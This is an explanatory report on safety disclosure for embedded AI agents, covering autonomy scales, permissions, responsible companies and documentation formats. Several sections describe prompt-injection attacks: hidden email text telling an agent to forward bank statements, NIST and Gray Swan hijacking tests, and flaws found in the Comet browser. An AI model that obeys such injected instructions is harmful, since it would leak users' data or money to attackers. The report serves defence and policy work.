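# Safety disclosure standards for AI agents in consumer and workplace tools

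## What is an embedded AI agent, and what is a safety disclosure?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is a feature of another product, such as an email client, an accounting package or a booking site. An agent safety document is a published account of one agent's design and permissions, the tests its developer ran, its known failures and the parties responsible for it. Developers of AI models already publish similar documents, such as model cards (short, structured documents on a model's intended use, performance and limits) and system cards (longer reports on the risks, tests and safeguards of a release). Such documents are still rare for agents.

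People disagree about what counts as an agent, and in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) do not endorse any one definition. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a practical definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It says an agent consists of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and left out chatbots that nobody has set up to act on their own. This distinction is the right one for safety because a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running bad code it wrote, while an agent can do the harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out.

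### One email, step by step

Suppose an office manager types "Find the latest invoice from Harris Plumbing and tell them we will pay on Friday" into an email client. A chatbot would write the message, but the manager would still have to look up the invoice, paste in the text and press send. An agent would go through more steps to handle the request.

The manager's sentence goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model, which consists of its instructions, planning loop, memory, tool connections and limits. The scaffold combines the sentence with the developer's standing instructions (such as "never delete mail") and a list of available tools, then passes them all to the model. The model only produces text and cannot open the mailbox, so it writes a structured request to search the mailbox for "Harris Plumbing", and the scaffold runs the search. Singapore's governance framework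 for agents, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises it, divides an agent a little differently, into model, instructions, memory, planning and tools.

A tool is a function through which the model can reach an outside system, for example to search mail, send a message or pay a bill. Many products now connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for building a custom connection to each new data source. Of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 20 support MCP, and the maintainers' release notes of July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Under the protocol, each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it expects, and the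 model chooses from the available tools.

The search works only because the manager once gave the email client permission to access the account. A server that follows the Model Context Protocol can limit the tools it shows the agent to those the user has authorised, so it need not show a "send" tool to an agent with read-only access. Permissions are much firmer than instructions because ordinary code enforces them whatever the model writes. An instruction such as "never delete mail" is only text, which the model will usually follow.

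The search result goes back to the model, which reads the invoice, drafts a reply and requests the send tool. The email client may then show the draft and wait for the user to click. The tool's server can also request confirmation. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, it can respond to a call with a notice that it needs more input, and the client repeats the call once the user has replied. Supabase, a database company, told the Model Context Protocol maintainers that its tools could use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

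A product's developer decides whether its agent asks for confirmation before acting. The Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, that applications ask before sensitive operations, and that they keep a log. It prescribes no user interface. A buyer therefore can't tell from the phrase "supports MCP" whether an email agent asks before sending. A server's list of tools may also change, so an agent can gain abilities after its developer has described it.

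Then the message leaves. Harris Plumbing has a written promise of payment, and the manager cannot take it back.

### When the email contains instructions

Suppose the plumber's email contained a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten bank statements to a certain address. The agent has to read the email to answer it, so the model receives the hidden line too. Text like this, in an email, web page or file, is called prompt injection when the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term "agent hijacking" when the text leads an agent into harmful actions, and traces the weakness to the way current agents combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

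A filter will not solve prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Web developers largely stopped that attack because a database can keep commands strictly separate from data. A language model cannot do this because it predicts each token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and he advises designers to limit what a system can do if it is tricked.

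David C passes on a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the rule were applied strictly, an email agent that had just read a stranger's message would lose the power to send or forward anything. This is good security, but it would remove most of the reason for having an email agent. Developers who want a useful product have to relax the rule, and readers of the safety document need to know how far they have relaxed it.

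### Five levels of autonomy

Developers choose how often an agent stops to ask the user, and a common scale describes this choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of five levels after the role left to the user. The examples in the table are illustrations.

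| Level and user's role | Controls the user must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval | A bookkeeper goes through the unpaid invoices and asks the agent to draft a reminder for one of them |
| L2, collaborator | Either side can hand work to the other, and both see the progress | A traveller chooses the hotel while the agent compares flights, and can take over the half-finished booking at any time |
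| L3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent plans and books most of a trip, and asks whether the traveller would rather leave early or pay more |
| L4, approver | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | The agent pays suppliers' invoices and stops only for large sums or a new bank account |
| L5, observer | An emergency off switch | Each customer email sets off the agent, which answers and files it; the shop's owner can read the log or shut the agent down |

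The difference between L2 and L3 is easy to miss. The user can take control at L2, but at L3 may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes.

An agent's autonomy level is not a risk rating, and it means little without a list of the agent's tools. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, since a very capable model has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. They also separate autonomy from the reach of the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator might run unsupervised all day without causing harm, while one with access to the whole inbox might stop to consult the user before every action.

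"Human approval" means even less on its own, because the same confirmation box can appear at L1 and at L4. The L1 user planned the work and knows what the click is for, while the L4 user sees the box after the agent has made all the decisions leading up to it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of L4, along with the difficulty of getting an agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

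Many products have no single level. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" mode of the same product at L3 to L5. They also found that on business platforms, a person sets up the agent at L1 or L2, but the agent then often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by a new email or a database change, with nobody involved while it works. For an embedded agent, it would make sense to state the level of each function and the default setting.

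*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that firms build for themselves, adopts the scale by Feng and colleagues and ties higher levels to stricter controls. Other scales use confusingly similar labels, so a document that gives an agent's level has to name the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, also covers an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

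How to measure autonomy is less settled. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. This seems to make the level depend on capability again, because an unsupervised agent that is bad at its job would fail the first round and could be rated less autonomous than a competent agent of the same design.

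### The companies behind one agent

The manager's email agent may be the work of several companies. A model provider trains the model. A platform supplies the scaffold and lets others build agents on it. A builder gives each agent its instructions, tools and data, and a deployer puts it to use. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. Its customers fill in templates for the agents' instructions and decide which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result "a joint product of the platform and the business user", in which neither side fully sees what the other has contributed. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren finds that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is similarly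 divided into the model, the application around it and the settings that users control.

European law divides these companies into providers, which supply an AI system, and deployers, which use one. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), explains that a company can count as the provider of an agent it has built and launched under its own brand, even if the model inside came from another company. A company that only uses the agent is normally a deployer, though it can become a provider. The agent's provider and the model's provider are therefore often different companies, and the word "provider" alone doesn't show which one is meant.

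### Three things called disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean telling people that they are dealing with an AI. For example, Harris Plumbing might want to know that an AI wrote the promise to pay on Friday. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for this kind of disclosure in 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and business platforms generally leave the decision to the customer. "Disclosure" can also mean incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority or the people affected that an agent has, for example, leaked a file or paid a fraudster.

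Publishing safety evidence is a separate task, which an agent safety document is meant to do. People should receive the evidence while they can still decide whether and how to use the agent. Doing one of the three tasks does not accomplish the others. For example, an email footer that mentions an AI assistant may be enough to disclose that AI is involved, but it does not show whether the assistant can also move money.

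### Who reads the document, and what they decide

A user has to decide whether to switch the agent on, which accounts to connect and which confirmations to leave in place. Most will decide on a settings screen in under a minute. Some will come back after something has gone wrong. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, gives the example of a customer who wants to contest an agent's refusal of a refund, or its decision to share data with a third party, but cannot find out how the agent made that decision.

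A business buyer decides whether to purchase the agent, what data and powers to grant it, and which staff must monitor it. The buyer also takes on legal risk. DRCF warns that a firm that deploys an opaque agent may breach consumer, contract or data protection law. Some buyers build their own agents on the product they bought, and they need technical information from companies further up the supply chain. In January 2026, NIST asked the industry what documentation from model developers would help downstream companies and, separately, about the state of user documentation.

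Regulators must decide whether a company's claims are accurate, whether to open an inquiry and whether to require publication. Staufer and colleagues think that voluntary reporting has fallen short and that structured requirements may be needed. Researchers must judge whether a test result is sound and comparable with another agent's, so they need to know the exact version, tools and settings that the developer tested. That much detail would overwhelm a user at the settings screen.

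Attackers can read public disclosures too. NIST also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public, and how companies could share such details with each other securely. A regulator or a business customer under contract can receive a full account of an agent's defences in confidence, but ordinary users have only the public version.

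## Why is the model's own documentation not enough?

The office manager's email agent may well run on a model with a long system card, which may report how often the model followed hidden instructions in its developer's tests. But the developer ran those tests without knowing whose mailbox the agent would read, whether it could send mail without asking, or whether it could reach the company's bank account. Staufer and colleagues argue that the behaviour that matters most for safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, not just the model's capabilities. They warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

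### One model with three sets of permissions

Suppose the email client comes in three versions with the same model and instructions. All three receive the plumber's email with the hidden line about bank statements, and the model follows such a line equally often in each.

The first version can only read mail. If the model obeys the hidden line and tries to forward the statements, it fails because the scaffold has no tool for sending. The attacker can still corrupt the agent's answer, for instance by making it report a false account number for the invoice, but the manager would have to make that payment personally and might notice the error. These limits hold only if the whole agent is read-only. An agent that reads mail and can also open web pages or fill in forms can pass the mail's contents to a stranger, even without a tool called "send".

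The second version can send messages, so the same mistake by the model now sends ten bank statements to a stranger, or a fraudulent message in the manager's name to every customer. The third version can also make payments, so the company can lose money before anyone checks the agent's work. The model's documentation would be identical for all three versions.

In January 2025, NIST published test data comparing five things an attacker might get an agent to do. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to mail out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Success rates differed greatly. NIST warned against dismissing data theft just because it succeeded less often, since it would do much more damage than an email to a stranger.

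Real products also differ in what they let an agent access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven web browsers with built-in agents. Browsers normally keep websites apart under a rule called the same-origin policy, so a malicious page cannot read a bank's page in the next tab. An agent that can read and act on both pages may carry information from one to the other, and the protection then depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

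Two of the seven products used Anthropic's Claude. Roesner and Kohlbrenner put Firefox, with Claude selected as its agent, among the browsers with stronger security and more limited agent features. They advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can insert its own code into web pages. This is not a controlled experiment, because the two products may have run different versions of Claude, and the safer browsers also do less. Still, the difference the researchers describe lies in the browsers, not the model. They also found that an attacker who got past an agent's defences might be able to plant text in its chat memory, where it could affect later conversations, a risk that products without memory don't have.

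Reflection, an AI developer, ran a cleaner comparison for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It put eleven models into the same scaffold and attacked each of them with and without a short rule in the scaffold's instructions to treat whatever a tool returned as data and never as a source of new instructions. Reflection measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. With the rule, the rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for a model called Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The share of ordinary tasks these models completed fell by at most about three percentage points.

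The rule also moved Inkling from the weaker of the two models to the stronger, and a second set of tests showed the same reversal. A buyer who compared the models' scores without the rule would have chosen the wrong one for any product that included it.

Reflection tested only one fixed attack, and it cautions that the results do not show how well the rule would work against attackers who adapt. The rule is also only an instruction, which protects less than leaving out the send tool.

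### The hijacking tests

A model's documentation is the natural place to report how easily hidden instructions can hijack the model, but even this figure can go out of date quickly. In its January 2025 tests, NIST used agents built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The tests ran in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and encounters data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

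NIST staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks using some of the user tasks in the office environment, called Workspace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already known. The model and its tools had not changed, so its developer could have reported the 11% figure in good faith shortly before the new attacks made it outdated.

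The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. In a further test with the five attacker tasks described above, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Whether a real attacker gets 25 attempts depends on the product. For example, a stranger can send an email agent as many messages as the mail filter lets through.

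Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and a later public contest covered many more models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

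The participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reasonably presents such differences as useful for choosing an agent's model, but a single model's rate also varied with the kind of agent. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly. Across all the models, direct tool use had the highest rate, at 4.8%, and coding the lowest, at 2.5%.

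Real attackers would usually have a harder time than the participants, who could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They add that even a low rate matters when an agent handles thousands of outside messages a day. If 1,000 hostile emails each had a 0.5% chance of success, about five would work. That would mean five misleading answers from the read-only email agent, but it could mean five fraudulent payments from the agent that can pay.

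Newer models still have this problem. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concluded that even the most robust models remain open to prompt injection. It tested Google's Gemini models with the protections outside the model switched off, so the results do not show how a finished Gemini product would perform. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests from October, an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent, though the rate varied widely between tasks.

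Several recent models did far better than this in Reflection's tests. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored at or close to zero even without the protective rule. But Reflection used a single known attack, and NIST's 11% also came from known attacks. The fixed attack succeeded about 3% of the time against Reflection's own model, Beam. Gray Swan then tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

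Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026. It has also started a public bug bounty that offers large prizes for successful prompt injections against the scaffolds companies use in their products. The bounty's results are closer to what a buyer needs to know than a ranking of models.

### The case of Perplexity Comet

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its agent can read pages and complete tasks using the accounts the user is logged in to. Staufer and colleagues place it at L4 to L5, the highest autonomy in their survey, because it works without approval once the user has set it a task. At the end of 2025, they found no safety evaluation of the agent, no outside testing and no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do). They did find research Perplexity had published on defending against prompt injection.

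By then, outsiders had already found serious flaws. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how hidden text on a web page could lead Comet's agent to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account when the user had only asked for a summary of the page. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, so they had a stake in the finding, but they give a detailed timeline. They reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. The flaw seemed to be gone on 13 August, but after publishing it on 20 August, they learned that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

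Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser summarising a web discussion needs the power to open the user's email and send messages. Perplexity, not the model's developer, decided what the agent could access while it wrote a summary, and a system card for the model would not list those powers. A more resistant model would still have made the attack harder.

Staufer and colleagues were right that Perplexity had published no outside test of Comet, but an outside firm had done one. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity paid for before the launch. In April 2025, the auditors showed several ways to extract a user's Gmail messages through the assistant. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. The write-up came out in February 2026, ten months after the work, so people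 who chose Comet in the meantime could not consider it. It gives no success rates and no results for the released browser.

The Decoder reports that Perplexity has also released BrowseSafe, a prompt injection detector that catches 91% of attacks. This test of the detector is useful, but it does not show how often Comet, with all its permissions, would act on the attacks that get through.

Outsiders kept finding problems in 2026. *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes flaws that could let an attacker take local files and even take over a password vault. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that in June the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data, and that most of the vendors had not fixed the flaw by the end of the month. *Researchers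 Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) identifies Comet as one of the six.

Some of the problems had little to do with the model. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and other browsers. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) describes a class action over whether Comet's switch for access to browsing history works, which testing the model would not show.

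### Would it be enough to test a few models well?

Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found that almost all rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They acknowledge that this concentration may make evaluation simpler. Evaluators could study a handful of models thoroughly, and everyone who built on those models would benefit. Asking for a safety document about every agent might therefore seem wasteful.

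The model's documentation still matters because the choice of model greatly affects safety. In the Gray Swan contest, the worst model's attack success rate was seventeen times the best model's. Many weaknesses also persist when a product uses the same model in a different setting. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They also tried the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. A small software company cannot retrain the model it rents, so the model's developer is the right party to find and report such weaknesses. Because so many products share a model, one bad update could also make all of them less safe at once.

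A product's risk depends on more than how often its model makes mistakes. HubSpot's Breeze agents and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent both run on OpenAI's models. Breeze works mostly inside the customer's own databases and business tools, which limits the harm it can do to outsiders, but its agents can run in the background without approval. ChatGPT Agent can act on outside websites, but asks the user before sensitive steps such as a checkout. It is hard to say which is riskier without knowing what a particular business has connected to them, and OpenAI's model tests cannot settle it.

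On some platforms, it is unclear which model's documentation a buyer should read. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different providers, so two customers of the same product may need to read different system cards.

Most of the defences that experts recommend are also outside the model. After comparing 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted content from steering it. Trail of Bits advises companies to give an agent only the permissions its main job requires, and NIST (2026) mentions this principle among the measures organisations have begun to adopt. Testing the model cannot show whether the maker of an email agent has followed this advice. A sensible agent safety document would name the exact model and version, refer readers to the model's own documentation for tests of the model itself, and add the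 facts that the model's developer could not have known.

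## How do model cards, system cards and agent cards compare?

A company that wants to document its email agent can choose from more than a dozen templates. Researchers designed about half of them for something other than an agent, such as a trained model, a set of tests or a program that helps judges decide on bail. These older templates still matter because the newer ones are partly based on them and some of their questions suit an agent well.

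### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany each released model. They were responding to cases such as commercial face-recognition systems whose higher error rates for darker-skinned women were discovered only after companies had started using them. The core of a model card is therefore test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

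A model card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None is strictly required, and Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to adapt the list. They also accepted that some developers would be unable to describe their training data.

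"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Both models return a score and cannot act on it, so the template has no heading for tools, permissions or human approval. The most useful heading for an agent is intended use, which includes a prompt for out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. The developer of an email agent could use it to advise against connecting a bank account, but the buyer would still not learn what the agent could do with a connected account.

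### FactSheets

Two months before the model card appeared, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed a format that suits agents better. *FactSheets* adapted the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its product meets a standard and supports this with its own tests. A FactSheet covers an AI service, the product a customer uses, which may contain several models. Arnold and colleagues chose the service because safe components can form an unsafe system, and a careful designer may also build a safe system from unsafe components.

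A FactSheet has five categories of questions: statement of purpose, basic performance, safety, security, and lineage (the history of the data and models). Someone buying an agent might ask several of the same questions, such as whether the output goes straight into "another tool or actuator" or a person reviews it first, whether a third party has tested the service, how someone could attack it, and whether people have any means of redress if it harms them. The supplier must issue a new version whenever the service changes, and may add test results but never remove old ones.

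Arnold and colleagues filled in a FactSheet for an imaginary fingerprint service that unlocks doors at call centres. The supplier admits that the output goes directly to the lock, that the service works less well for manual labourers, that no third party has tested it and that it has no mechanism for redress. However, suppliers can also answer "Proprietary", as this one does when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance.

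The fingerprint service can take only one action, while an agent chooses among many. A FactSheet doesn't list tools, describe permissions or state an autonomy level. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) object to FactSheets for a different reason, that they mix evidence about a model with facts about the service around it. This objection is fair when comparing models, but for an embedded agent, the facts about the service are the ones most often missing.

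FactSheets also cover products that several companies build together. A seller that uses another company's component would include that company's information, ideally as a separate FactSheet. HubSpot, for example, would attach a FactSheet from OpenAI to the one for its Breeze agents. Arnold and colleagues expected customers to press sellers for this information, and sellers to press their suppliers.

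### Two kinds of system card

The name "system card" refers to two different documents. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses it for the scorecard from a formal audit of software that helps decide on bail or credit. The card has 56 criteria in a grid of four rows (data, model, code and system) and four columns (development, assessment, mitigation and assurance). The results are drawn as four concentric circles, with a coloured arc for each criterion, from red for the worst result to green for the best.

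Some of the criteria are stricter than anything in the formats that came later. A system with no human oversight fails the oversight criterion whatever its purpose, and even a low-risk system must let people overrule it. An agent would probably fail if its user only watched while it sent messages that nobody could retract. Another criterion is whether there are remedies when the system causes harm without anyone being negligent. The grid also covers operator training, maintenance plans and insurance, but has no place for an agent's tools or memory. Gursoy and Kakadiaris left it to others to set the standards for awarding each colour, so two auditors could easily colour the same system differently.

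AI laboratories do not name their reports on new models consistently. The reference list of the *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a project that scores AI documentation, includes "system cards" for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but "model cards" for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4.1. The titles are therefore a poor guide to the contents. The reports are usually far longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for a model card.

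A laboratory's system card has no fixed headings. The laboratory decides what to test and what to publish, and no outside auditor grades the results. A system card for an agent can therefore describe every tool and confirmation step, or omit them all.

### Cards for test results

Dhar and colleagues designed the EvalCard after reviewing 68 papers on how developers report their tests. The card has headings for the types of input and output tested, languages, capability evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party risk assessment and footnotes. Each score must appear with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to come with a procedure for challenging its claims and a named team to respond.

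The format makes gaps easy to see. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has "N.A" in every cell under safety evaluations and third-party risk assessment. The card also gives a score of 57.6 for "tool integration", which is a benchmark score for the model but could be mistaken for information about an agent. The score doesn't show which tools a product gives the model.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a newer, similarly named format. It would combine the reporting template with records of test runs and descriptions of benchmarks, and show different views to different readers. The format is deliberately permissive and does not work as a checklist.

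Some of the team that later surveyed 30 agents had already designed a card for the circumstances of a test. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, list six things that readers need to know:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and whether that was the model or also the scaffold
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time and money they had
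- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and where to send corrections

Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All this can go into an existing model card or system card as an extra section.

The team then scored 20 published evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each point, and the average was 0.86. Reports did best on stating their limitations, at 1.30, and worst on how the auditors were chosen and paid, at 0.15. Thoroughness varied widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging from 0.56 to 1.44. The scores covered only reporting, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for review.

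For agents, the most valuable item on an audit card is the one where auditors should state what would make their findings obsolete, such as a change in the system's components or in how people use it. An audit of a read-only email agent would then expire when the developer added a tool for sending email. The card does not describe the agent itself, so it can only supplement another document.

### Safety cases

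Unlike a card, which gives developers headings to fill in, a safety case has to prove a claim. Engineers developed safety cases for industries in which a failure can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes their spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, the evidence for it and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, that the system is safe enough, so showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests isn't sufficient.

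The developer of the email agent might claim that it will not send financial documents to strangers. The argument could be that the scaffold blocks attachments to any address outside the user's contacts, and the evidence could be the scaffold's code and a series of attempted attacks. The scope would specify the version, tools and settings for which the argument holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this kind of claim, in which safety depends on certain constraints, as one of its main types.

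*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not count evidence about one deployment of an agent towards claims about another. On this view, tests of the read-only email agent could not support any claim about the version that makes payments, even though both use the same model.

A safety case requires more of a developer than any card does. It can become very long, and engineers are supposed to maintain it for as long as the system is in use. It also has no standard list of contents, so a developer that makes a narrow claim about bank statements can leave out the agent's memory. A buyer would find it hard to compare two products whose developers chose different claims.

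### Formats made for agents

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) used the name "agent card" for its entries on 67 agents. It covered whole systems and excluded language models on their own. The following year's edition, by Staufer and colleagues, describes fewer agents in more depth, with 45 fields for each. Four fields record why the agent qualified for the survey, such as how often people search for it. The other 41 fall into six categories:

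- product overview (8 fields), including price, advertised use and typical customers
- company and accountability (8), including the legal entity, its policies and the standards it claims to meet
- technical capabilities (8), including models, memory, what the agent can observe and what it can do
- autonomy and control (5), including the autonomy level, which actions need approval and how to stop the agent
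- ecosystem interaction (4), including whether the agent identifies itself to people and websites
- safety, evaluation and impact (8), including guardrails, sandboxing, internal and third-party tests, bug bounties and known incidents

The field on approval is unusually precise. It records which actions need the user's approval, whether one approval also covers all later actions, and whether the user can withdraw it. Staufer and colleagues also use "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something does not exist. In most templates, both cases appear as a blank.

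A test of the underlying model does not normally count as a test of the agent, but this rule was hard to apply. Staufer and colleagues chose Claude Code for the sample entry because its documentation was so thorough, yet even there the safety evaluation fields mostly point to the model's system card.

Outsiders compile the Index from public sources without testing anything, so it contains only what companies choose to reveal. For each platform, it describes the most capable agent a customer could easily set up, which may differ a lot from the one a particular customer runs. The format is not yet stable, as only 9 of the 41 fields are unchanged from the first edition and 16 are new.

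Staufer and colleagues wrote that no comparable framework existed for documenting agents. Several now exist, but they serve different purposes. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules for one agent in one setting. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which must be to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. A rule for the office manager's agent might deny (effect) the email agent (subject) the power to send (action) a bank statement (resource) to anyone outside the company (condition). Any exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

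The file has ten required sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, links to outside standards such as the EU AI Act, and references. A program checks that the file is complete and consistent. For example, it checks that the company keeps its logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews.

Mavračić's Policy Card is the only one of these formats built around permissions, and it can state them exactly. But the checking program examines only the card, so a card could pass every check even if the product enforced none of its rules. Mavračić writes that the card "tells the agent what it must and must not do". If that means only that the model reads it, the card is another instruction rather than a real permission. The format lets code enforce the rules but doesn't guarantee that it will. It also has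 no section for safety test results.

*The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) offers a companion planning document that users and developers fill in together before they build an agent. They record the benefits they expect, the risks and the data involved. The canvas sensibly subtracts the time people will spend supervising the agent from the time it should save. Lobentanzer does not intend the document to be enforceable, and a plan is not evidence of how the finished agent behaves.

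Exgentic's template, *Agent Cards*, is closer to a model card. It has a machine-readable header and seven sections: agent details, architecture, models, supported environments, evaluation results, limitations and how to run the agent. The architecture section covers planning, memory, tools and recovery from errors. Exgentic's rationale is that two agents with identical benchmark scores can differ greatly in cost and in how they fail. The template is very useful to a developer choosing an open-source agent, but it has no section on permissions, approvals or security.

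The US Department of Energy's *Agent Card Template* shows that at least one large public body wants a standard record for its agents. The department calls the template "the basic unit of documentation for your agents" and promises more guidance. The notes beside its examples refer to "the model card", so the department may have adapted the template from a model card.

The most elaborate format comes from healthcare. *AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) presents an ontology, a formal vocabulary of 252 types of thing that lets a computer search and check descriptions of agents. Its agent cards cover an agent's components and tools, its clinical use, evaluation, the origin of its data and code, and governance, which includes human review, overrides, fallback plans and incidents. The cards separate what a model's developer intended from what the hospital's agent does with the model, a distinction that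 would be just as useful for an accounting package.

Li and Tao of the Mayo Clinic used the vocabulary to check 279 papers on healthcare agents, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Reporting on the agent's architecture was incomplete in 84.6% of the papers, and reporting on governance and safety was incomplete in 82.8%, but reporting on evaluation was incomplete in only 25.8%.

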